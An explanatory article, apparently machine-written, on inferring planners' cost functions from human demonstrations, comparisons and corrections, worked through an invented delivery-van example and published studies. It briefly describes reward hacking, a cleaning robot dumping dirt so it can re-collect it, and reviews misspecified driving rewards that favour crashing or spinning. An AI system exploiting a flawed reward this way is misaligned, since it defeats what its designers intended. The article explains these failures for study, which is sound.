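# Learning a planner's cost function from human choices and demonstrations

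## What a planner's cost function is and why it is learned from people

A planner is a system that predicts the results of possible courses of action and picks the one with the lowest cost. Satellite navigation systems and driverless cars both contain planners. A cost function is a rule that assigns a cost to each plan, meaning a whole sequence of actions, such as a route across a city or the path of a robot's arm. Engineers can write this rule themselves or infer it from people, by recording the roads that drivers take or by asking which of two plans somebody prefers. Machine-learning researchers call inference from recorded behaviour "inverse reinforcement learning", and control engineers call it "inverse optimal control". Economists, who have long estimated preferences from choices, have their own names for it.

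### A model, a cost function and a search

A planner has three parts: a model that predicts what each action leads to, a cost function that scores the predicted result, and a search for the plan with the lowest score. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) gives the usual mathematical form for a self-driving car planning its movements over a short period ahead. The car's state at step i, xᵢ, includes quantities such as its position and speed, and the controls uᵢ are acceleration and steering. The model is an equation, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), which gives the next state from the current state and controls. The cost function J assigns a number to each step and another to the final state, and the search looks for the controls that minimize the sum of these numbers.

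The same formulation also requires the state and controls to stay between upper and lower bounds, and the car to stay in free space, which means outside any region where it would collide with something. These limits are hard constraints, which rule out any plan that violates them, whatever its cost. The planner therefore rejects a plan that ends in a crash before comparing costs, however much time the plan would save. Some moral rules can also be written as hard constraints.

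The mathematics of choosing a route is simpler. The model is a map with travel times, and Hu and colleagues name Dijkstra's algorithm and A-star as representative searches. Dijkstra's algorithm starts at the depot and repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest total cost until that route ends at the destination. Navigation programs commonly use it to find the shortest path, but it works for any cost that adds up street by street and is never negative. A programmer can therefore get different routes from the same search by changing the costs assigned to the streets.

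### Three routes for a delivery van

Take an invented example. A van has to get from its depot to a customer, and the map offers three routes. Minutes taken and kilometres of residential street are the features, that is, the measured properties of a plan that the cost function may count. The cost function is

cost = minutes + w × residential km

where w is a weight, the number that multiplies a feature. Minutes also have a weight, which is 1.

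| Route | Minutes | Residential km | Cost if w = 0 | Cost if w = 1 | Cost if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| B | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| C | 11 | 0.5 | 11 | 11.5 | 16 |

With w = 1, the planner picks C. With w = 0, residential streets add no penalty, so it picks A, the fastest route. With w = 10, it picks B, which takes four more minutes than necessary but avoids houses altogether. The map and the search are the same in all three cases. In general, the planner picks A when w is below 2/3, C when w is between 2/3 and 6, and B when w is above 6.

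The weight is the most minutes the planner will add to a route to keep the van off one kilometre of residential street. This is a trade-off rate, and in a cost function with many features it is the ratio of one weight to another. Only these ratios affect which plan is chosen, because doubling every weight doubles every cost and leaves the order of the plans unchanged, so the weight on minutes can stay at 1.

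Much of the literature uses utility (in economics) or reward (in reinforcement learning) instead of cost. Both are cost with the sign reversed, so the plan with the lowest cost is always the plan with the highest utility. Route C at w = 1, for example, has a cost of 11.5 and a utility of −11.5. Reward is usually given at each step and added up over time, often with later steps counting for less, but results about learned rewards still apply to learned costs.

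### The trouble with setting the weight by hand

The dispatcher who runs the van may well know that it should keep away from people's homes where practical. But that rule doesn't settle whether avoiding half a kilometre of homes is worth two extra minutes, and the search needs a number for that trade-off.

The difficulty grows with the number of features. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car in front, stays well away from pedestrians and the curb, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well. They conceded that the aim may be easy to state in English, perhaps as the driver's "personal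 happiness", but nobody knows how to compute that from quantities a program can measure. They reported that in practice engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

Researchers have also found it hard to design cost functions by hand for other machines. *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation* reports that getting good results from a robotic car usually requires careful hand-engineering of the trade-offs, while demonstrating a few good trajectories is much easier. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, had the same problem with robot arms, in tasks such as placing a dish gently in a rack. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, agrees that reward functions are hard to design, but warns that people often give robots poor demonstrations, partly because a robot with many joints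 is awkward to steer.

The people who hold these views build methods for learning costs, so they might be expected to find fault with setting costs by hand, but the van example shows that the difficulty is real. An engineer who tries w = 1 and then w = 5 on the three routes sees the planner choose C both times and has no reason to prefer either value. If roadworks then close route C, a difference appears that these tests could not reveal. With w = 1 the van takes A, at a cost of 12 against 14 for B. With w = 5 route A costs 20, and the van takes B.

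AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about this gap because a capable planner finds the plan that scores best on its cost function and ignores anything the function omits. In a textbook example, a cleaning robot earns reward for each bit of dirt it picks up, so its best plan is to dump the dirt out and pick it up again indefinitely.

### Working back from plans to costs

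The forward problem is to find the lowest-cost route given w. The inverse problem is to find which w would account for the routes people took. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists some of the people who face the inverse problem. A labour economist watches workers choose between job offers and wants to know the utility function behind their choices. A health economist has a record of doctors' treatment decisions and wants to know how the doctors trade risk against benefit. An engineer has recordings of expert helicopter pilots. In each case the data contain situations and actions but not the reward.

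Suppose an experienced driver, free to choose, takes the van along route C. If she always picks the plan with the lowest cost to her, and cares only about minutes and residential kilometres, her w lies between 2/3 and 6. On another morning she can reach a customer in 20 minutes with 2 km of residential street or in 23 minutes with none, and she takes the slower road. The fast road has a cost of 20 + 2w and the slow one 23, so her w must exceed 1.5. Together, the two choices put w between 1.5 and 6. Real drivers are less consistent than this, so practical methods include a choice precision, a number for how reliably a person picks the lower-cost plan. Even with all the data, more than one cost function may fit.

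The inverse problem also takes more work than the forward problem. Finn and colleagues point out that many standard methods solve the forward problem as a step in solving the inverse one. To judge a candidate cost function, the program must find the best behaviour under it and compare that with what people did, then adjust the candidate and repeat. This is trivial when there are only three routes, but for a robot arm with unknown dynamics, solving the forward problem even once may be very hard.

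Engineers and economists arrived separately at the inverse problem of inferring objectives from behaviour. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, sought all the cost functions that would make a given control law optimal, and gave a complete analysis for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. In economics, Daniel McFadden's 1973 work made it possible to infer preferences from one-off choices, and in 1987 John Rust extended the approach to decisions that affect later ones. Rust studied when to replace a bus engine, a problem that Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues (2025) still use as the standard test case in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*. Economists call such work structural estimation because it seeks the preferences behind behaviour. In machine learning, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse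 reinforcement learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Kang and colleagues prove that their most common models are equivalent. The economists' model attributes the variation in people's choices to factors the observer cannot see, whereas the machine-learning model attributes it to a preference for varied action. Both models yield the same choice probabilities, so no record of behaviour can show which explanation is right.

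### Learning a cost and copying behaviour

A more direct way to use the driver's records is to copy them. Basic imitation learning fits a policy, a rule that maps situations directly to actions, without inferring the purpose of those actions. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes copying, which reproduces "how" an expert solves a task, from inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward that explains "why" the expert acts that way.

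For the van, the difference appears when a new customer moves in across town. A copy of the driver's behaviour records that she takes route C to an existing customer, but it has no entry for the new address. The cost function still applies, because it scores any road by its minutes and its kilometres of residential street. One road to the new customer takes 20 minutes with 5 km of residential street, and the other takes 22 minutes with 1 km. At w = 1 their costs are 25 and 23, and any w above 0.5 favours the slower road. The driver's two earlier choices put her w above 1.5, which implies that she would prefer the slower road.

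Abbeel and Ng made the same point about highway driving, where following an expert's recorded path would fail because the traffic is different each time. In a simulated grid world, one of the simple methods they used for comparison was pure copying. The program repeated the expert's action in any position where it had seen the expert and moved at random everywhere else.

Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". The ant trained by an imitation method failed completely. The ant could develop a new crawling gait when its reward was learned by a method designed to separate the goal from the mechanics of the original body. The theorem behind that method applies only when each action has a single possible outcome in a given state and the reward depends on the state alone, and many economic decisions meet neither condition.

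Economists want portability for a different reason, which is to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that a statistical summary of past purchases cannot show what a tax cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated the same owners' choices under other rates. The simulation predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions, though the reliability of this result depends on how accurate the estimated preferences are.

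Google Maps is a real counterpart of the van, and in August 2026 Rawat and Rust still knew of no larger published application. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, learned route preferences from recorded trips and reported that this improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent at a global scale. According to Rawat and Rust, the model used 110 million trips and had 360 million parameters, compared with the van's single parameter, w.

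One advantage of copying is that it doesn't assume people choose well by their own standards, which every method for inferring a cost assumes in some form. According to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, copying also trains faster than reinforcement learning, and a copied policy can handle unseen situations that resemble the recorded ones. Copying may be enough for a firm whose vans visit the same forty addresses every day.

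A learned cost carries over to new situations only as far as its features capture what the person cared about. Suppose the driver took route C to avoid a school on route A and does not mind residential streets in general. A weight on residential kilometres would still reproduce her choice among the three routes. But near an address with many houses and no school, the planner would send the van on a detour she would not have made.

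## Choosing the terms of the cost function

If nobody measures schools, the driver's cost function can't include them, however much data there is about her routes. Before fitting the function, the designer therefore has to choose what to measure, which units to use, and what formula will turn the measurements into a single cost.

### From aims to measurements

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) suggests listing everything that people want from a task and asking why each item matters. Someone who wants to avoid traffic and construction usually wants to save time, so trip duration in seconds covers both. Avoiding tolls becomes trip cost in dollars. Passenger discomfort is harder to measure, and the paper proposes a satisfaction score for it. The paper includes no experiment showing that people who follow this procedure end up with better features.

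Asking "why" reveals a problem in the van example, because residential kilometres are only a stand-in for what the dispatcher cares about, which is presumably noise near bedrooms and danger to children. A kilometre of quiet houses set back from the road brings less of both than a kilometre of terraced houses.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) also advise measuring outcomes and letting the planner work out how to achieve them. They reviewed 19 published reward functions for self-driving cars and judged that at least 13 rewarded a designer's idea of good technique, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Researchers often add such terms to speed up learning. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages lane changes that would move the car away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

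Two features can also count the same thing twice. A penalty for collisions and a charge for repairs both include the damage to the car, so the damage weighs more than the designer intended. Shi and Knox propose drawing a diagram of which measurements cause which others, and dropping a measurement when the ones already chosen account for all its causes. An algorithm then finds the cheapest sufficient set. The method works only if the designer knows the causal relationships.

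### Units and trade-off rates

The van's w = 1 means one minute per residential kilometre. If the programmer measures residential street in metres, the same preference needs w = 0.001, so the size of a weight alone is not enough to determine how much a feature matters.

With more features, every pair has a trade-off rate. Suppose the dispatcher adds tolls:

cost = minutes + 1 × residential km + 2 × tolls in euros

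One euro is now equivalent to two minutes, which values the van's time at €30 an hour. Dividing the weight on residential street by the weight on tolls gives 0.5, so the planner will pay up to 50 cents in tolls to avoid a residential kilometre. The dispatcher never stated that price and may find it far too low. Working out such rates is a quick way to find mistakes.

Some features are hard to measure in any sensible unit. Knox and colleagues tried to define progress towards a destination as the share of the route covered. By that measure, a taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although the researchers would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

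They also propose expressing every feature in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, a figure for pricing small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. A plan that adds a one-in-ten-million chance of killing somebody would then cost an extra $1.16. The prices still act as weights, and somebody has to set them, but people can argue about a price more easily than about an unlabelled coefficient.

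### An audit of hand-written driving rewards

Knox and colleagues used the same kind of arithmetic to find out what published driving rewards implied about safety. From the 19 publications they reviewed, they picked ten to study closely. They often wrote to the researchers for missing details, and could do the calculation for nine of the ten.

The first test compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash the higher score.

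The second test asked how often a car could crash before a reward function favoured leaving it parked. Let G be the total reward for a trip, and p the probability of arriving safely. The break-even point is the p at which

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes halfway)

An invented function could give 0 for staying parked, 10 for arriving and −90 for crashing. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected score when the probability of arriving, p, is 0.9, or nine successful trips for each crash. If a trip is 10 km long and a crash happens halfway through, this is one crash every 95 km. Any car that crashes less often has a higher expected score for driving than for staying parked.

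Even the most cautious of the nine published functions would approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans do, by Knox and colleagues' estimate. One of the nine came from work presented as a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply. The estimate is also rough, but the teenagers' true crash rate would have to be 2,000 times higher to match what the most cautious function allows.

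Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy collision penalty can teach a program that learns by trial and error to keep the car parked. They suggest raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves. They also found that all eight groups that described how they chose their numbers had adjusted weights or features by hand until the trained car behaved acceptably.

Later work has addressed the problem, but the practice continues. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate driving rewards apart from the audit's manual checks, and describes those as hard to apply in such a complex domain. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of the validation. Its software searches a formal model of the car and its reward for undesirable cases, such as one where other rewards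 make up for a loss of safety, and shows them to the designer before training.

Hand-written weights still appear in recent papers. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 1.5 points per unit of forward progress, 10 for reaching the target and −5 for a collision. If the unit is a metre, 3.3 metres of progress offset a crash, and a car that crashes halfway along a 100-metre road scores at least 70, while a parked car scores zero. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead uses a large collision penalty, intended to outweigh every other driving objective. Whether a penalty does so depends on the other rewards available over a whole trip, and the audit checks this arithmetically.

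### Four ways to combine the features

The van's formula is a weighted sum, the commonest form, but a designer can choose others.

| Form | Cost of a plan | Data needed | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f is a feature | Least, if the features are few | A trade-off rate for every pair of features |
| Neural network over features | N(f₁, f₂, …), where N is a learned function | More, because N can take many shapes | Trade-off rates near one plan, which may differ near another |
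| A parameter for each place or edge | Sum of cₑ over the streets e on the route | Trips over every street that matters | Which streets are costly, but not why |
| Dense cost map | Sum of M(x, y, t) over the plan's positions and times | Most, because every cell needs a value | A picture of costly areas, but not why they are costly |

A weighted sum cannot express every reasonable preference. Suppose route C took 13.5 minutes instead of 11. It would beat A only if w were above 2.33 and beat B only if w were below 1, so no weight would select it. Yet a driver might sensibly choose it, since it saves half a minute compared with B and passes only half a kilometre of houses. She may feel that the first few houses hardly matter and that the disturbance adds up after that.

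A neural network could learn this pattern from enough choices. Alternatively, the designer could keep the weighted sum and add a feature, such as the square of residential kilometres. Shi and Knox, following Ng and Russell, prefer adding features because the result stays readable and the weights are easier to find. In their method, the number of comparisons a person must answer grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

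Some experiments support the claim about data. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) learned weighted sums from simulated preferences about pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. The weighted sums needed substantially fewer comparisons than a neural network that learned a reward from recorded behaviour. They also used a short list of well-chosen features, which may explain part of the difference.

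Giving each street its own parameter, as Google Maps does, could account for the driver who avoids the school. The cost of the school's street would rise because drivers avoid it, even if nobody had recorded where schools are. But a parameter learned for one street would not help in another town or on a street with no recorded trips.

A cost function can also combine different forms. *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning* (2018) adds a neural network to a readable weighted sum. In simulations, the network accounted for a variable missing from the sum, and the sum's weights were correct. This still required the variable to be in the data.

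### Costs only for futures the car can reach

A dense cost map divides the area around a car into small cells and gives each one a cost at each moment. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) object that the car could never reach many of those cells in the next few seconds. They argue that training the map on these cells spreads the learning signal over irrelevant space, makes optimization less stable and makes the places the car can go harder to distinguish from those it cannot. They point out that planners with dense maps have often performed worse than planners that directly predict a path.

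Their alternative, published in October 2026, generates 512 three-second trajectories that the car could physically follow, grouped into 16 types of manoeuvre. A neural network gives every trajectory a cost between 0 and 100 at each time step, under each of six predictions of what other road users might do. For the first second the planner uses the highest of the six costs, and after that it averages them, weighted by the probability of each prediction. It then blends the lower-cost trajectories within each group and picks the group with the lowest cost.

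The training data include the trajectory a human driver took in each scene. The network learns to give that trajectory a lower cost than each alternative, by a margin that grows with the alternative's distance from it. The margin is much larger for an alternative that hits something or leaves the road, even if it is very close to the human's path.

On nuScenes, a standard collection of recorded drives, the new planner's paths were on average 0.71 metres from the human's, against 2.11 for the dense-map planner ST-P3. Its plans led to a collision in 0.07 per cent of cases, against 0.71 for ST-P3. SparseDrive-B, which predicts paths directly, did slightly better on both measures, at 0.58 metres and 0.06 per cent. On 2.58 hours of German driving, for which none of the systems had been trained, the new planner's collision rate was 0.68 per cent, against 2.73 for the smaller SparseDrive-S and 0.87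 for Alpamayo 1.5, a model more than 100 times larger. Alpamayo stayed closer to the human's path.

These results are good evidence for the whole design but weaker evidence against dense maps. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the map, because ST-P3 also processes camera images with a different network. The tests were "open-loop", meaning the researchers compared plans with recordings instead of having a car drive them. The learned costs also separated safe from unsafe trajectories much less well in Germany. They scored 0.63 there, compared with 0.86 on nuScenes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

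Engineers can't read trade-off rates from the costs, but they can override the costs. For instance, when a traffic light transmits that it is red, the planner can raise the cost of entering the junction to 100 without retraining.

### When a feature is missing

A missing feature does not simply drop out of the calculation. Features that tend to occur with it take over some of its influence. Suppose the driver would spend three minutes to avoid passing a school and does not mind houses at all. If her city has, on average, one school for every four residential kilometres, then each of those kilometres comes with a quarter of a school. A fit that omits schools will tend to give residential street a weight of 3 × ¼ = 0.75. More generally,

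learned weight ≈ true weight + (weight of the missing feature × how much of it comes with each unit of the recorded one)

Statisticians call the extra part omitted-variable bias. For ordinary linear regression, the formula holds exactly on average if the last quantity is measured with the other recorded features held fixed. It is a guide for models of choice. In a city with one school per ten residential kilometres, the same driver's stand-in weight would be 0.3.

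The bias can also hide a preference. *Omitted Product Attributes in Discrete Choice Models* examined households' choices among cable, satellite and antenna television. Better packages tend to cost more, so leaving quality out of the data makes households seem less sensitive to price than they are. Correcting for the missing attributes, by either of two methods, substantially increased the estimated response to price.

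*Omitted variables and misspecified disturbances in the logit model* (2005) reports that in the logit model, a standard model of choice, omitting a feature pulls the remaining weights towards zero, even when that feature is unrelated to the recorded ones. This makes the person's choices look more random than they are. If all the weights shrink in the same proportion, the trade-off rates do not change, because they are ratios of weights.

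Information missing from medical records can make good doctors look careless. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up 25 per cent of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard method may rate B as the better treatment and class a quarter of the decisions as mistakes.

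### Finding the missing features

*Specification Analysis for Quantal Choice Models* gives some support for including every feature as a precaution. It concludes that superfluous variables do not stop the other weights from converging on their correct values as data accumulate, whereas omitting variables can change those weights. With finite data, however, extra features can mislead the learner. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), a simulated robot arm's speed happened to correlate slightly with reward in the training data. The learned reward favoured speed, and the arm ended up spinning very fast. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to screen out features that are irrelevant to a person's instruction before learning. In simulation, this matched or beat a method that fed the instruction directly to the reward model.

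Inconsistent choices can show that the records are missing information. If the driver takes different routes on two mornings when the minutes and kilometres are identical, she may be choosing at random, or she may know something that wasn't recorded. Benac and colleagues calculate the smallest amount of extra information that would make every recorded decision look nearly optimal. This amount indicates how much may be missing, but it counts genuine mistakes as missing information. It also doesn't identify what is missing, so somebody still has to ask the driver.

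Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, used the variation between demonstrations to decide what a robot should ask about. When people demonstrate how to carry a cup of coffee, the features they neglect vary much more between demonstrations than the features they attend to. If the distance from a laptop varies widely, the robot says that it is uncertain about the laptop and requests more demonstrations. Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by about 2 per cent of the possible range, while extra demonstrations without one made it slightly worse. The explanations in the study always named the correct feature, so the study tested whether asking helps, not whether the robot can identify the right feature to ask about.

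In October 2026 the same researchers replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot showed two movements that differed in the neglected feature and asked which was better. After five questions in simulation, concentrating on neglected features gave results 13 per cent better than a standard way of choosing questions. Telling people which feature to watch also helped in a second study of 12 people, but one participant was unsure how much to prioritize it over the others. The same difficulty appeared in the simulations when only one feature had been neglected. Telling the simulated person to attend to that feature alone helped at first and then made results worse, because the answers gave no information about how to balance it against the rest. Learning the trade-off between two features requires a question in which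 both change.

Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so they can recover a neglected feature, such as the laptop, but not one missing from the list, such as the school. Language models can help write the list. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had one model play a person with a stake in the task and another interview it about that person's aims. This produced a short list of features, with code to measure each one. The weights were then learned from comparisons between imagined outcomes.

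Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored each reward function by how closely its ranking of outcomes matched that of a known target, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. On one insulin task, a language model that wrote the whole reward function from a realistic description scored 0.27. A longer method, which proposed features and then learned their weights from comparisons that a language model answered using the same description, scored 0.85. On one traffic task, however, direct writing did better, scoring 0.27 while the longer method scored near zero. No human answered any of the comparisons, and the researchers acknowledge that people may struggle to judge imagined outcomes that could not physically happen.

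Watching a planner at work can reveal missing cost terms that an interview does not. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote many reward functions for a racing game, and the system kept those that agreed best with earlier preferences. It trained a driving agent on each and showed the best agent to a person, whose comments guided the next round of reward functions. Similarly, if the van's dispatcher showed the driver the planner's routes and asked what was wrong with them, the driver might mention the school on the first morning.

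## Collecting demonstrations, choices and corrections

With the features chosen, the dispatcher still needs weights. The van's driver can provide evidence about hers in at least seven ways.

| Kind of data | What the driver does | What it reveals | What it costs | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Drives her own route | She prefers it to the other routes open to her | A whole trip, and skill at the controls | Clumsiness and habit look like preferences |
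| Comparison | Picks one of two routes on a screen | One trade-off | A few seconds, many times over | She may judge by appearances |
| Correction | Changes one turn in a proposed route | What was wrong with that proposal | Somebody has to review proposals | The turns she leaves alone look approved |
| Rating | Scores a route out of 10 | How good she finds it | A few seconds | Scores depend on what she expected |
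| Take-over | Grabs the wheel of an automated van | Going on looked worse than stopping | Constant attention | The cause stays unknown |
| Stated weight | Says a residential kilometre is worth three minutes | The trade-off rate itself | Very little | She may never have thought about the number |
| Stated reason | Says why she picked a route | Which feature decided it | Slightly more than a comparison | The list of reasons may omit the real one |

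### One model for all of them

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that most such evidence has the same structure. A person picks an option from some set, and is more likely to pick an option if it leads to a plan with a lower cost. To learn from the choice, a program needs to know which options the person had and which plan each option stands for. The probability that she picks option c is then

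P(c) = exp(−β × cost of c) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all the options

where β is the choice precision. At w = 1 and β = 1, a driver with the three routes in front of her takes C 59 per cent of the time, A 36 per cent and B 5 per cent. The program works backwards from her choice and gives more credence to weights that make it more probable.

When a person compares two plans, her options are the two on the screen. When she gives a demonstration, her options are all the plans she could have carried out, which nobody lists. When she corrects a robot arm by pushing it, her options are all the pushes she could have given. Each push stands for the original movement, smoothly bent to pass through the new point. These movements all end in the same place, so the correction gives no information about how much she wants the arm to get there. When she can switch a machine off, her options are to do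 so or to do nothing. Switching it off stands for the plan so far followed by the machine standing still, and doing nothing stands for the plan the machine was about to complete. A driver who takes the wheel interrupts the machine's plan and also gives a short demonstration of what to do instead.

Treating feedback as a choice can change what a program should infer from it. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how its performance compared with their expectations. A driver used to excellent routes may therefore give a decent one 4 out of 10, which the program should interpret as "worse than the route I expected". Similarly, a robot told to keep out of the water could obey by never moving, but the program should infer that the person doesn't want this, because they would otherwise have told it to stay still.

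The same reasoning applies to weights that a designer writes down. The designer chose them from the weights that gave good behaviour in the situations the designer looked at. If the dispatcher settles on w = 1 after trying it on the three routes, that is equally good evidence for w = 5, because both values send the van along C.

### When the program assumes the wrong options

A program that learns from a demonstration has to guess which options the person considered, and it may guess wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy design catches her eye. She never notices the plain packet beside it, which has more peanuts and costs less. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

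The van driver's choice could mislead a program in the same way. Suppose her w is 3 and she doesn't know about route C. She takes B, which has a cost of 14, rather than A, which has a cost of 16. If the program compares B only with A, it correctly infers that w is above 2. If it also treats C as an option she rejected, it wrongly infers that w is above 6.

A wrong guess can even reverse the learned preference. Suppose roadworks missing from the map have closed routes A, B and C. Two roads remain, both taking 18 minutes, one with 3 km of residential street and the other with 4 km. The driver takes the first because it passes fewer houses. If the program compares her choice with A, B and C instead of the other open road, only a w below −8 explains it. The planner would then make detours to drive past people's homes.

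Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch between the real and assumed options, in small grid worlds where a robot had to avoid lava and reach a goal. They measured how much true reward the robot lost by using the wrong set of options. The median loss was zero for all five kinds, so the mistake often made no difference to the robot's behaviour. But losses were sometimes large for the kind in the roadworks example, where the program wrongly assumes the person could choose the best plan and also doesn't know about some of the person's real options. The average loss for this kind was 2.06, compared with 0.23 and roughly zero for the two most similar kinds, and the largest loss was 24.7.

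The researchers suggest assuming a large set of options, because this makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. But the robot in the peanut example went wrong because it assumed too many options. Where possible, it would be safer to ask the driver which routes she considered. The program can also detect some mistakes. If she takes a route outside the set it assumed, that set is wrong, and the program can fall back on a cautious default.

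### How much each answer is worth

Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the program supplies the options, but each one provides little information. If the driver drives route C when A and B are also available, her choice implies that w is between 2/3 and 6. If she just says that she prefers C to A, her answer gives only the lower limit.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how much different kinds of feedback narrow the range of possible weights. With five pieces of simulated feedback, demonstrations narrowed it most, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations. A comparison can involve any two plans, including bad ones that no competent person would demonstrate.

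Counting answers ignores the time they take. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) timed a person judging clips from a car-racing game. Labelling one moment of driving as good, neutral or unsafe took 1.7 seconds on average, and comparing two clips took 7.1 seconds. Even so, 20 minutes of comparisons produced considerably better driving than 20 minutes of labelling.

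In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback across ten tasks, with about 10,000 examples of each. Descriptions, which assign a value to a whole group of similar situations, generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best on one swimming task. However, the software produced each description by averaging the true reward over the group, which a person probably could not do reliably.

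### Demonstrations first, then questions

If demonstrations are best for a rough estimate and comparisons for a precise one, it makes sense to use both. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called DemPref. A person first demonstrates the task, which gives the program a rough idea of the weights. The program then generates pairs of movements for her to compare, to reduce the remaining uncertainty. In one version, she ranks each new pair together with her demonstration, and the winner replaces the demonstration in the next round, so every question includes at least one reasonable movement.

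Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, extended the method and argued for collecting demonstrations before asking questions. The program doesn't influence the demonstration, so it will be the same whether it comes first or last. But the program can choose better questions once it has seen the demonstration. If the driver has already shown that her w is between 2/3 and 6, it needn't ask about routes that differ only for a w above 10. The researchers proved that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as the reverse order. The argument is conclusive for a single question. With several, the program picks the best next question each time, which may not produce the best series. In simulations, starting with demonstrations had a small but consistent advantage.

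In a simulated driving task, one demonstration and 10 comparisons taught the program as much as 30 comparisons alone. But for a simulated robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three demonstrations were worse than one.

Bıyık and colleagues also worked out when the program should stop asking questions. Every question has a downside, such as the time it takes the person to answer, and the program should stop when no remaining question would provide enough information to justify it. Applying this rule requires deciding how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth. An answer to a two-way comparison provides at most one bit. The researchers tuned this exchange rate on 100 simulated people, and the rule then stopped at close to the best moment with another 100.

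Fifteen people tried DemPref on a real robot arm, which had to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained the robot once with five demonstrations, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot did the task better after the training with comparisons, and more of them wanted to use that system again. They did not find it significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each comparison. The demonstrations were awkward to give because people had to steer the arm from a keyboard.

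In a second study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 people answered questions about the real arm. Half the questions came from an older method that often showed two almost identical movements. The other half came from a formula that favours questions whose answer the program can't predict but the person can give with confidence. People found the formula's questions easier in all three tasks.

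### Asking for a reason

A comparison shows which route a driver prefers, but not why. The driver may choose one because it is slightly quicker or because the other passes a school gate when children are going home, and the program records both answers the same way. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the simple remedy of asking about safety as well.

The researchers trained a simulator on 600 recorded drives from a car-racing game. A person then drove in the simulator for about five minutes, sometimes going off the road on purpose, and the software cut these drives into short clips. The person was shown pairs of clips and said whether each clip was safe. If only one was safe, it automatically counted as the better one. If both were safe, the person said which was better or called it a tie. The 500 questions took about 66 minutes, compared with 62 for ordinary comparisons that allowed ties.

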